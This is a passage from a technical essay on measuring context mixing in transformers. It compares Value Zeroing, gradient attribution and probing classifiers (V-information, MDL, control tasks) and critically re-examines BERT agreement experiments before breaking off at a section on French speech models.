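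The separator now ranks first because its weight of 0.7 is applied to a replacement vector containing content the separator never supplied. Li and Janson call this spoofing. Averaging over separators in other texts would avoid it, because that average would be close to the separator's own value. So "the mean" specifies a replacement only if we know which tokens were averaged.

In a counterfactual replacement, we could replace the value vector of *pictures* with that of *picture* from the singular version of the sentence. The score then measures only how much of the difference between singular and plural arrives through the noun's value vector, and excludes everything the two nouns have in common. If the two vectors are the same, the distance is zero, and if the singular vector is (0, −2), it is 0.21. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) found that counterfactual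 replacement of neurons reduced accuracy more than zero or mean replacement did. The paper describes this as expected, because the replacement pushes the model towards the wrong answer.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts all these replacements on one scale, where +1 is a component's normal value, −1 is its value on an input with the opposite answer, and 0 is the midpoint. Suppose the value vectors are (0, 2) for *pictures* and (0, 1) for *picture*. The midpoint is (0, 1.5), and zeroing *pictures* lands at −3, well past the singular at −1, so Value Zeroing would overstate how much the layer's output depends on number. In another pair of sentences, where the singular vector is (0, −2), zeroing *pictures* would land exactly on the midpoint and remove the number signal without overshooting.

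The choice between zero and the mean sometimes makes little difference. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated small sets of units in seven language models on BLiMP, a benchmark of grammatical contrasts also used in the Value Zeroing study. In five of the models, the performance drops under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.988 or higher. The mean activation in those models was close to zero, so the two replacements were nearly the same. The correlation was lower for Gemma (0.766) and GPT-2 (0.541), whose mean activations often differ significantly from zero. In visual reasoning, *Evidence-RL* (2026) found only a small advantage for a local mean over zero. The local mean scored 0.669 at telling cases apart and zero scored 0.641, where 0.5 is chance.

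*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* varied the distance but always used zero as the replacement. Zero seems a reasonable default for BERT's value vectors because of how BERT treats separators. A result that depends on small differences between tokens should be repeated with the mean over comparable tokens as the replacement.

### Tokens that act together

Removing one token at a time can misjudge tokens whose effects depend on each other. Suppose the feed-forward network produces a signal capped at 1, and two cue words each supply 1. Removing either word leaves the signal at 1, so both words score zero, even though removing both brings the signal to zero. Now suppose the signal appears only if both words are present. Removing either word eliminates it, so each word's score equals the whole signal. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first case an OR gate and the second an AND gate, and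 observe that this kind of removal finds all the parts of an AND gate but misses the inputs to an OR gate.

*Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) makes the same point about redundant representations and compares removal with the Shapley value, which adds the tokens in every possible order and averages how much adding each one changes the result. In both cases above, each word gets 0.5. That is better than zero for the redundant words, but the Shapley value, unlike removal, doesn't distinguish words that are each sufficient from words that are both necessary. It also takes a lot of computation, because the number of combinations doubles with every token. A sentence of ten tokens has 1,024 combinations, while Value Zeroing needs ten recomputations per layer.

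Redundancy affects Value Zeroing less than it affects tests that delete a word and look at the model's answer. The attention sum is linear once the weights are fixed, so removing either of two redundant cues still changes the sum. Within the layer, the effect can disappear only in the normalisations and the feed-forward network. Later layers can also offset a removal, but this doesn't change a score computed at the layer's output. Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup" heads that make up for a disabled head, by about 70% in one study. Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of this apparent repair is existing opposition that weakens as the signal it opposes is removed.

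Because cosine distance grows roughly with the square of the change, it also understates contributions spread over several tokens. If the cue's contribution of (0, 0.40) came from two tokens supplying (0, 0.20) each, zeroing either one would give a distance of 0.0128, and the two distances would add up to less than half of the 0.0538 from zeroing both. With $n$ equal contributions, each token's score is roughly $1/n^2$ of the score for zeroing them all, and the scores sum to about $1/n$ of it.

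This matters a lot in speech, where a word covers many tokens. *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) studied models that transcribe French, where words average about 19 audio frames. It zeroed the value vectors in all of a word's frames together and averaged the effect over the frames of the target word. If the frames contributed equally, zeroing them separately and adding the scores would have given the word only about a nineteenth of its joint score. The same problem affects written words that a tokeniser splits into pieces, but much less severely.

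Contributions can also cancel each other, like those of the two extra words in the discussion of ALTI. Value Zeroing gives about 67% to one of these words, 29% to the other and 4% to the cue. The two words' contributions are equally long, but their scores differ because they have different directions relative to the rest of the sum.

In *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024), Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi applied Value Zeroing to Wikipedia biographies in which two to six words, such as *actor* and *he*, each reveal the gender of a final pronoun that the model has to predict. From the middle layers on, BERT's scores favoured the earliest cues, and fine-tuning concentrated them on the first. GPT-2's scores favoured the last cue. The first cue was usually a name, but the patterns stayed the same when the researchers replaced the names with pronouns. Norm-based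 scores gave consistent results, while raw attention and rollout showed no clear pattern.

These results describe what each cue adds while the others are present. A low score for the later cues in BERT doesn't mean that BERT wouldn't use them if the first cue were missing. Zeroing the first cue while keeping the attention weights fixed wouldn't settle this either, because BERT might attend more strongly to the later cues in a sentence that never contained the first one. Testing this requires changing the text and letting the model recompute its attention.

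### Gradient scores at intermediate layers

Researchers usually apply gradient scores to the input words, but the same calculation works for the representations at any layer. Let $y$ be the model's score for the correct verb and $x_j$ the representation of token $j$ at the chosen layer. Gradient times input is

$$g_j = x_j \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_j}$$

Gradient times input estimates how much $y$ would fall if $x_j$ were replaced by zero, assuming the gradient stays constant as $x_j$ goes to zero. Li and Janson object that gradients are local, so they can misrepresent a component's importance in a strongly nonlinear model.

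Integrated Gradients, the method that Kobayashi and colleagues used for the feed-forward network, averages the gradient between a baseline $x'$ and the actual representations $x$:

$$IG_j = (x_j - x'_j) \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_j}\bigg|_{x' + \tau(x - x')} d\tau$$

The scores add up to the difference between the model's output at $x$ and at $x'$. DeepLift also uses a baseline, but replaces each nonlinear unit's slope with the ratio of the change in its output to the change in its input. For a hidden unit with a zero baseline, this ratio is $f(u)/u$, which DecompX also uses.

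With the two redundant cues, the signal has already stopped growing, so its gradient is zero and gradient times input gives both words a score of zero. Integrated Gradients gives each word 0.5 because it also counts the first half of the path, where the signal is still growing. DeepLift also gives each word 0.5. These two methods can handle a kind of redundancy that removing one token at a time misses, but they need a baseline, which again raises the question of what counts as absence.

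A more basic problem with using gradients to measure context mixing is the choice of output to differentiate. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* took the gradient of BERT's word-prediction output for the correct label with respect to the token representations at each layer. This gradient measures how the final prediction responds to a token's representation through all the remaining layers, whereas Value Zeroing measures how the target token's representation changes within one layer.

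These scores can differ widely. Suppose the toy layer is the last in the model, its attention weights are held fixed, and the output score is the second coordinate of the target. Gradient times input then gives the cue 0.40 and the other tokens zero. If the output score were the first coordinate instead, gradient times input would give the cue zero. Value Zeroing gives the cue 99% in both cases because the layer's output is the same.

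The gradient also depends on the layer at which it is taken. Suppose layer 9 is the last to move anything from *pictures* to the masked verb, directly or through other words. Before layer 9, the gradient with respect to *pictures* can be large, because information at that position still has to move to the mask. After layer 9 it is zero, because that position can no longer affect the prediction. At the output of the final layer, every token except the mask has a gradient of zero, because the model predicts the verb from the mask's vector alone.

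This explains why the gradient scores in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* highlighted the cue words only in the early layers and grew steadily towards the embeddings. The paper concludes that such scores are unreliable for analysing context mixing layer by layer. That is right for context mixing, but the gradients measure how much the answer still depends on what is stored at the cue's position. This dependence should shrink as the information moves to the mask, so the pattern doesn't show that the gradients are wrong.

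Brunner and colleagues took gradients of a hidden representation instead of the final answer. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* cites their work and objects that a gradient between two vectors ignores the size of the input vector. Multiplying the gradient by the input, or by the input's difference from a baseline, would meet that objection. The resulting score would be much closer to Value Zeroing, but it would also include a token's effect through its key, because the gradient would pass through the attention weights.

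Scores for the same output depend on the method used to compute them. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) scored the components of five language models with a version of Integrated Gradients and with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a signal that conserves the total attribution from layer to layer. The two sets of scores for the same example had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) found that gradient-based methods that did well in tests using counterfactual replacements did much worse in tests that set components to zero.

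## What a probing classifier measures

Most context-mixing scores are the same whether a token's contribution marks the subject as singular or plural. A probe can distinguish the two, but it must be trained on labelled sentences.

### The procedure

To probe for grammatical number at the masked verb, researchers take these steps:

1. Collect sentences like "The pictures of some hat [MASK] scaring Marcus", and label each one singular or plural according to its subject.
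2. Run the model on every sentence with its weights frozen, and save the masked verb's vector after each layer.
3. For each layer, train a separate classifier to predict the label from that vector alone.
4. Test each classifier on sentences left out of its training, and plot the results by layer.

The usual first choice is a linear probe, $\operatorname{softmax}(Wr + b)$, where $r$ is the representation. With two labels, the probe compares a weighted sum of the coordinates of $r$ with a threshold. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe adds one or more layers of nonlinear units before the final softmax layer.

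*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* probed the masked tokens in its 2,138 test sentences. It used the same two labels for verbs, determiners such as *these*, and pronouns such as *themselves*. It also probed the embeddings (layer 0) as a baseline without context.

Leaving whole nouns out of the training data is a stricter test than leaving out only sentences. If *pictures* occurs in both the training and the test sentences, a probe could identify the noun from the mask's vector and output the label it learned for that noun. That would show that the vector identifies the noun, but not that BERT represents plural subjects in a shared way.

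### Information that is present and information a probe can use

To count as encoded, the number $Z$ need only have some mutual information with the representation $R$:

$$I(Z;R) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid R)$$

Here $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the number, which is one bit if both labels are equally common, and $H(Z \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the representation is known. This standard is very easy to meet. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) assumes that BERT never gives two sentences the same vector. Each vector then identifies its sentence, so it contains all the information the sentence does.

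The same reasoning applies to the masked verb. Softmax weights are always positive, so the first layer mixes a little of every word into the mask's vector. If different sentences always produce different vectors, the mask's vector contains the full bit of information about grammatical number after layer 1, and a plot of mutual information would be flat from there to layer 12. (This argument ignores the limited precision of computer arithmetic.) Probing curves rise over many layers, so they must measure something other than mutual information.

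Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that depends on who is reading the representation. They choose a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors, such as all linear probes, and define the remaining uncertainty by the best predictor in the family:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[r](z)\big], \qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Z) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid R)$$

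Here $f[r](z)$ is the probability the predictor gives to the correct label, and $\varnothing$ means the predictor sees no representation. The result, $I_{\mathcal{V}}$, is called V-information. If the family contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with encryption. An encrypted message contains the same information as the plain text, but someone without the key can use almost none of it. Decrypting the message creates usable information, although no processing can increase mutual information. A transformer layer can likewise make grammatical number easier to extract without adding any information about it.

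### A label that a linear probe cannot see

Suppose the masked verb's representation is $(a, b)$, where each coordinate is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The subject is plural if the two signs differ and singular if they match, which is an exclusive-or (XOR) code. The vector determines the subject's number exactly, so the mutual information between them is one bit.

A linear probe computes a score $s = w_1 a + w_2 b + c$ and converts it into a probability. The scores average to $c$ over the plural vectors, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and also over the singular vectors, (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The probe's loss is a convex function of the score, so its average over each pair is at least the loss at $c$. A probe that gives every sentence the score $c$ has an average loss of at least one bit per label, which is the loss from guessing, so the linear V-information is zero.

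A straight line can, however, put three of the four vectors on the correct side, so a linear classifier chosen for accuracy alone could score 75%.

Both a small MLP and the model itself can learn the code. If the next layer's feed-forward network adds a third coordinate equal to $ab$, a linear probe will read the number perfectly. Probing accuracy would then jump at that layer, even though the layer took no information from other tokens.

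*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) discusses a similar case in a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to distinguish black pieces from white ones reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for whether a piece belonged to the player about to move reached 99% in the fourth layer. A piece's colour is the XOR of whose piece it is and which colour is to move. The network probably represents both of these, but not their XOR, in a form a linear probe can read.

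### What limited data changes

V-information is defined using the best predictor in the family, and finding that predictor may take more labelled examples than researchers have. The accuracy of a trained probe is therefore a third quantity, which also depends on the size of the training set. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error from estimating V-information on a sample. For typical families, this bound shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples, and it is larger for families that can fit more complicated patterns.

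Limited data can distort a probe's results enough to make them impossible. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector whatever its context. By their theory, BERT's vectors contain at least as much information about a word's part of speech as fastText's, because they also identify the word. In Turkish, however, the uncertainty remaining after training was 0.36 bits per word with BERT and 0.23 bits with fastText. BERT did better than fastText in only five of the eleven languages. The shortfalls reflect what the probes learned from the available data.

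*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of V-information that applies to single examples and can be negative. If guessing gives the correct number a probability of 0.5 and the probe gives it 0.9, the sentence scores about 0.85 bits. If the probe gives it 0.2, the sentence scores about −1.32 bits. These values allow probes and mixing scores to be compared sentence by sentence, but they depend on the whole set of sentences used to train the probe. An average over a subset, such as sentences with a distractor, is not strictly the V-information of that subset.

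### Control tasks and untrained models

A probe with many parameters can do well by memorising which label belongs to which word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving each word a random part-of-speech tag, the same one in every sentence. A probe can learn this control task only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

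They ran the test on ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs that has one layer of fixed word vectors and two layers that use context. On the first contextual layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. An MLP with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The MLP's extra 0.1 points on real tags are therefore weak evidence about ELMo. Reducing the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on real tags by only 0.1 points. Dropout, a common way to reduce overfitting, did not reliably raise selectivity.

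Another control replaces the trained model with an untrained one. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's word vectors but passed them through an LSTM with random weights:

| Representation | Accuracy on real tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first contextual layer | 97.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second contextual layer | 96.6% | 31.4 |

A probe on the second layer is barely more accurate than one on random weights and less accurate than one on the first layer, but it is the most selective of the three. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to recover from the second layer, so a probe there has to rely more on something closer to part of speech. The table also shows the same linear probe scoring 75.7%, 71.2% and 65.2% on random tags across the three representations, so the control score must depend partly on how clearly each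 representation identifies the word, and not only on the probe.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a more extreme case of this problem. Its prompting-based probe reached 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That gap, called selectivity, was the smallest of any probe in the study, but the paper's other comparisons suggested the opposite ranking. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone.

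The original control task doesn't work for a masked verb, because every target is the same [MASK] token and would receive the same random label. A better control would assign a random label to each subject noun. If the probe predicts these random labels nearly as well as the real ones, it may just be recognising nouns. If the test sentences use nouns that weren't in the training sentences, accuracy on the random labels has to fall to chance, and any success on the real labels must come from something that nouns with the same label share.

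Researchers still use controls of this kind, adapting the labels to whatever the probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Earlier positions succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by recognising the position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main results beat this control, so they must have used something besides position. The average margin was 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

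### Should a probe be simple or strong?

Hewitt and Liang ask whether a successful probe shows that a representation encodes a property or only that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues reject the choice. A probe's loss gives a lower bound on mutual information:

$$I(Z;R) \geq H(Z) - H_q(Z \mid R)$$

The last term is the probe's average loss in bits on new data. The bound gets tighter as this loss falls, so they recommend the best-performing probe, however complex. They also object to selectivity because it rewards probes that are bad at memorising, and memorising words is a large part of knowing a language.

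The two sides also interpret the same errors differently. Hewitt and Liang found that their MLP often labelled *Systems* in names like "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe usually did not. They suspect that the MLP was combining separate cues that a word is plural and that it is a proper noun, which would make it a less faithful guide to what ELMo represents. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the MLP made fewer mistakes overall than the linear probe.

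*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that the disagreement over controls is smaller than it looks, because randomising the labels, as in a control task, is equivalent to randomising the representations as a way to control a probe. The question of how complex the probe should be remains.

Pimentel and colleagues are right if the question is whether information is present at all. But their theorem nearly settles that question in advance, and they conclude that future work should measure how easy information is to extract. A linear probe suits that purpose in a transformer because the next layer's queries, keys and values are linear functions of its input (after normalisation in a model like GPT-2). Attention can therefore act directly on information that a linear probe can read. If an MLP probe succeeds where a linear probe fails, the information is present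 but may need further processing before attention can use it.

### Minimum description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures ease of extraction as the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the representations. A good code uses $-\log_2 p$ bits for a label that the probe predicted with probability $p$. A correct label takes about 0.04 bits if the probe gave it a probability of 0.97, one bit at 0.5, and about 5 bits at 0.03.

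The receiver also needs the probe, and sending its weights would cost bits too. Online coding avoids this by having both sides train the same probe as the labels arrive:

1. Divide the $N$ examples into portions that end at $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = N$.
2. Send the first portion without a probe. With $K$ possible labels, each one costs $\log_2 K$ bits.
3. Train a probe on all the labels sent so far. The receiver can train an identical copy from the same starting weights.
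4. Use the probe to encode the next portion, add up the bits, and repeat until every label has been sent.

The total is the minimum description length, or MDL:

$$\text{MDL} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \ \sum_{n=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}(z_n \mid r_n)$$

Here $p_{\theta_i}$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples. The probe always predicts labels it has not yet seen, so memorising old ones helps only if they are useful for the new ones. Compression compares the total with the cost of sending every label without a probe:

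$$\text{Compression} = \frac{N \log_2 K}{\text{MDL}}$$

Suppose we probe two layers for number on 1,000 sentences. The probes end up equally good but learn at different speeds:

| Sentences | Layer A: bits per label | Layer A: total bits | Layer B: bits per label | Layer B: total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–125 | 1.0 | 125 | 1.0 | 125 |
| 126–250 | 0.8 | 100 | 1.0 | 125 |
| 251–500 | 0.4 | 100 | 0.8 | 200 |
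| 501–1,000 | 0.2 | 100 | 0.2 | 100 |
| All | | 425 | | 550 |

Compression is 1,000/425 = 2.35 for layer A and 1,000/550 = 1.82 for layer B. A test of the final probes would probably find no difference between the layers, but grammatical number is easier to learn from layer A.

Voita and Titov repeated the control task on ELMo with an MLP of two hidden layers. On ELMo's fixed word vectors, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the code for the random tags was 302 kilobits long, compared with 173 for the real ones. Accuracy was higher on the random tags for eight of the ten probe sizes tested, while the code was shorter for the real tags at all ten. The ranking of ELMo's two contextual layers by accuracy also changed with the random seed, but their ranking by code length did not. Voita and Titov separately compared the trained model with a version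 that had random weights above the word vectors. On the first contextual layer, the probe was only slightly more accurate for the trained model (97.8% against 95.7%), but the code was about a third shorter.

They also tried variational coding, which counts the probe's weights directly in the code length and removes hidden units that don't shorten the code overall. A probe on the first contextual layer started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each and kept 55 and 35 units for the real tags, compared with 272 and 260 for the random ones. Variational and online coding led to the same conclusions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites earlier work in which variational coding often overestimated the length, while online coding came much closer. Online coding is also easier to add to an ordinary probe.

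Compression depends on the balance of the labels and the amount of data, as well as on the representation. A value of 1 means no gain over guessing only if the labels are equally common. If 90% of the subjects were singular, a probe could reach a compression of about 2.1 by learning only this proportion. If we sent another 1,000 labels from layer A at 0.2 bits each, compression would rise from 2.35 to 3.2 with no change in the representation. Comparisons between layers avoid both effects when they use the same labels and portions.

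MDL still requires choosing a type of probe. With the XOR code, a linear probe's compression would stay at about 1 however much data it received, while an MLP's would rise once it learned the rule.

### Conditional probing

Researchers usually subtract the baseline's score from the representation's score. Hewitt and colleagues point out that this can hide what a representation adds. For example, a representation might encode parts of speech only for the few words whose tag depends on context. A baseline that uses only the word's identity can predict most tags, so the representation would score below it, despite containing the information the baseline lacks.

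Conditional probing gives the baseline $B$ to both probes:

$$\text{Perf}([B; R]) - \text{Perf}([B; \mathbf{0}])$$

One probe receives the baseline $B$ and the representation $R$, and a second receives the baseline and a vector of zeros. The difference between their cross-entropy losses, in bits, estimates $I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Z \mid B)$, the usable information about the property $Z$ that the representation adds to the baseline.

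Conditional probing can change comparisons between layers. ELMo's advantage over its word vectors in predicting coarse parts of speech falls from 0.20 bits in the first contextual layer to 0.16 in the second with simple subtraction, but only from 0.22 to 0.20 with conditional probing. In RoBERTa, a model closely related to BERT, subtraction suggests that part-of-speech information decays in the later layers. Conditional probing shows that the information already available from the word vector decays, while the information that depends on context lasts into much deeper layers. The choice of method did not change the trends for named entities or sentiment.

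For the masked verb, conditioning on the embedding would change little, because the mask's embedding contains no information about number. The mask's representation at an earlier layer would be a more informative baseline. The choice of probe still matters, because a linear probe given both the baseline and the representation would miss number if number were the XOR of one bit from each.

### What current surveys recommend

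In their survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider probes suitable for showing that information is present, comparing layers and finding hypotheses to test. They advise against concluding that a property is absent because a probe performs poorly, or that the model uses the property because a probe performs well. They recommend the simplest adequate probe, control tasks, and repeated runs with different seeds and data splits.

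They also warn that a complex probe might construct a property out of random noise, and suggest that small test sets are the likely reason. That seems right, because if representations and labels are independent, V-information is zero for any family of probes, so success on a large set of new examples can't come from noise. However large the test set, though, a probe can still succeed by using something merely correlated with the label.

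Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linear representation is well defined only for a particular model, location, feature and dataset. By that standard, "BERT encodes number at layer 9" is too vague. A probing experiment could support the more specific claim that a linear probe, trained on a stated number of BLiMP sentences, predicts the subject's number better from BERT's layer-9 vector for the masked verb than from its layer-8 vector.

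## Experiments that compare mixing scores with probes

In two studies from 2023, Hosein Mohebbi, Willem Zuidema, Grzegorz Chrupała and Afra Alishahi ran context-mixing scores and probes on the same models and compared the results layer by layer. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* introduced Value Zeroing and tested it on BERT, and the second paper applied the same approach to speech recognition in French. The models are much smaller than today's language models, so the results are now mainly of historical interest, but the studies remain the most direct test of whether the two measures agree.

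### The BERT experiment

The sentences came from BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other, which differs by a single word, is not. The researchers chose five sets of pairs on which language models were already known to be accurate, and masked the word that differed.

| Agreement between | Example | Right / wrong word | Cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun and the noun it refers to | Many teenagers were helping [MASK]. | themselves / herself | teenagers |
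| Determiner and noun | Jeffrey has not passed [MASK] museums. | these / this | museums |
| Determiner and noun, with an adjective | Sara noticed [MASK] white hospitals. | these / this | hospitals |
| Verb and subject, with a distractor | The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne. | do / does | pictures |
| Verb and subject | Kristen [MASK] fixed this chair. | has / have | Kristen |

The five sets contained 4,276 sentences in total, which the researchers split in half. They used one half only to fine-tune BERT to choose between the right and the wrong word at the mask, and took all the measurements on the other half. Accuracy was 96% before fine-tuning and 99% after, and the paper reports results for both versions of the model.

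An automatic parser identified the cue words and may have made errors. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that an earlier benchmark of the same type had marked the wrong words as subjects. That paper used a parser with extra checks to build a set of 29,000 subject–verb examples. BLiMP's short, template-based sentences are probably easier to parse than the natural text in that set.

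### Cue alignment

For each sentence and layer, the researchers took all tokens' scores for the masked position and divided them by their sum. They then measured cue alignment in two ways. The dot product of the scores with a vector that is 1 at the cue and 0 elsewhere gives the cue's share of the total. Average precision depends only on how the tokens rank, and equals one divided by the cue's rank if the cue is a single token.

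In the toy layer, raw attention gives the cue 20% and ranks it second, so its dot product is 0.20 and its average precision is 0.5. Norms and Value Zeroing both rank the cue first, so both have an average precision of 1, but their dot products are 0.70 and 0.99. The dot product therefore depends on details of the score that do not affect the ranking, such as the squaring in cosine distance.

Value Zeroing gave higher cue alignment than the other context-mixing scores across BERT's layers. Raw attention did worse than random scores, which would give the cue about 10% in a ten-token sentence. Norms of the weighted value vectors did much better than raw attention, but the improvement disappeared when the score also included the residual connection and the first normalisation. GlobEnc and ALTI also did poorly when applied to single layers without rollout.

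High alignment does not by itself show that a score is accurate. The argument for using alignment is that BERT could not fill the mask correctly without the cue, so an accurate score should be high for the cue. BERT's high accuracy suggests that information from the cue reaches the mask, but it does not show at which layers or by what route. A score that always assigned 100% to the cue would have perfect alignment at every layer, even at layers that mix no information from the cue into the mask.

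The position of the cue may also make the test easier. In three of the five examples above, the cue is next to the mask or one word away from it. A score that simply gave nearby words higher values would do fairly well on such sentences. The study compared the scores with random numbers, but not with a rule that picks the nearest noun. The sentences with a distractor are the most useful for checking this, because *Martha* is closer to the mask than *pictures*.

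### The comparison with a probe

A probe can provide evidence that doesn't depend on assumptions about where the cue should matter. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* hypothesised that if a mixing score is reliable, a probe should decode number agreement more effectively from the masked token at layers where the score aligns better with the cue. The researchers measured decoding by compression, using Voita and Titov's online coding, and measured cue alignment with the dot product. They then computed the rank correlation between the two across layers.

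| Score | Pre-trained BERT | Fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Raw attention | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Norms of weighted value vectors | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Norms with the residual | −0.35 | −0.24 |
| Norms with the residual and first normalisation | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| GlobEnc, single layers | −0.01 | −0.12 |
| ALTI, single layers | −0.01 | −0.12 |
| Gradient times input | −0.96 | −0.99 |
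| Integrated Gradients | −0.86 | −0.77 |
| DeepLift | −0.97 | −1.00 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.65 | 0.64 |

The paper describes Value Zeroing scores as highly correlated with probing performance. It concludes that when Value Zeroing indicates that a layer uses cue words to form the masked token's representation, "these representations are in fact better at encoding number agreement". It cites the negative correlations as part of its argument against using gradient scores for single layers.

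The word "uses" in the paper refers to context mixing, not to a causal effect on BERT's choice of word. The paper tested for that effect separately by blanking out input words.

The fine-tuned model also showed two clear jumps in compression, from 1.52 to 1.72 at layer 4 and from 2.03 to 2.45 at layer 9. These are the layers where cue alignment was higher too. Compression is a ratio, so the size of a jump is easier to judge in bits. The probe used the masked tokens of the test half, or about 2,138 sentences, and sending their labels without a probe would take one bit each. The code length at a layer is therefore 2,138 divided by the compression:

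$$\frac{2138}{1.52} - \frac{2138}{1.72} \approx 164 \text{ bits}, \qquad \frac{2138}{2.03} - \frac{2138}{2.45} \approx 181 \text{ bits}$$

The two jumps save similar amounts, about 0.08 bits per sentence, although the one at layer 9 looks twice as large in compression. Going from layer 4 to layer 8 saves about 190 bits in total, or 47 per layer, so each jump is between three and four times as large as the average step in that range.

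### How much the correlations can support

Each correlation compares two rankings of only 12 layers. If the layers were independent, approximate 95% intervals would be 0.10 to 0.90 for a correlation of 0.65 and −0.10 to 0.85 for a correlation of 0.52. But each layer takes the previous layer's output as input, so the layers aren't independent and the real uncertainty is greater. Measuring more sentences would make each layer's averages more precise, but the correlations would still be based on 12 layers.

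The gap between Value Zeroing and norms is too small to rank them. For 12 layers, Spearman's rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\sum d^2}{286}$$

where $d$ is the difference between a layer's two ranks. Take two layers that are three places apart in compression and four places apart in cue alignment. If they swapped places in the alignment ranking, the sum would change by 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 and the correlation by 0.08. This equals the entire difference between Value Zeroing (0.64) and norms (0.56) in the fine-tuned model. The pre-trained model shows a gap of 0.13 in the same direction, but this is hardly independent confirmation, since the fine-tuned model started from the same weights.

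Raw attention's correlation is far enough below the others that the difference seems more meaningful, particularly because raw attention also had the worst cue alignment. The correlation alone would still be weak evidence because the intervals are wide. The gradient scores have the strongest correlations in the table, but two measures that both change steadily with depth can produce correlations that strong.

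The norm-based scores illustrate a different problem. Adding the residual connection changed the correlation in the pre-trained model from 0.52 to −0.35. The residual changes only the mask's own contribution, so the correlation must have reversed because the scores were divided by a different total, as happened in the toy layer when the cue's share fell from 70% to 25%.

The correlations therefore concern each token's share of a layer's mixing, and they depend heavily on whether the shares include what was already in the mask's representation. Value Zeroing and plain norms both exclude the residual, which may explain much of their advantage over the other scores in the table. Correlations for the raw distances would show whether layers that mix in more from the cue in absolute terms also have higher compression, but the paper doesn't report them.

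The argument is also partly circular. The hypothesis applies only to a "reliable" mixing score, and the paper treats a high correlation as evidence that a score is reliable. A low correlation could therefore mean either that the score is unreliable or that mixing and decodability don't go together at that layer. To test the hypothesis, we need a separate reason to trust the score, such as the way Value Zeroing is constructed.

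I would also hesitate to generalise beyond this task.

All five sets test the same singular–plural distinction. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* pools them, so a strong relationship in one set could hide a weak one in another. The averages also can't show whether the probe predicts number best for the sentences with high cue alignment.

The paper repeated only the cue alignment analysis on two other masked language models, RoBERTa and the generator of ELECTRA. Value Zeroing again had the highest cue alignment, both before and after fine-tuning. The paper reports the comparison with a probe only for BERT.

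### French words that sound the same

Mohebbi and colleagues tested speech models on French words that sound the same but are spelled differently, such as *livre* ("book") and *livres* ("books"). A model that transcribes *Elle a perdu les livres* ("She lost the books") can't get the final *s* from the sound of the noun. To spell the noun (the target) correctly, it has to rely on the determiner *les* (the cue), which sounds different from the singular *le*.

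The researchers searched the French test set of Common Voice, a public collection of recorded speech, for sentences of this kind. They kept 1,000 recordings in which every model had transcribed both the cue and the target correctly. A determiner fixes the number of a noun in 720 of them, a pronoun fixes the number of a verb in 257, and a noun phrase does so in the other 23. Because the recordings include no errors on these words, the data can't show whether cue contribution or decodability is lower when a model makes a mistake.

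They studied two families of models:

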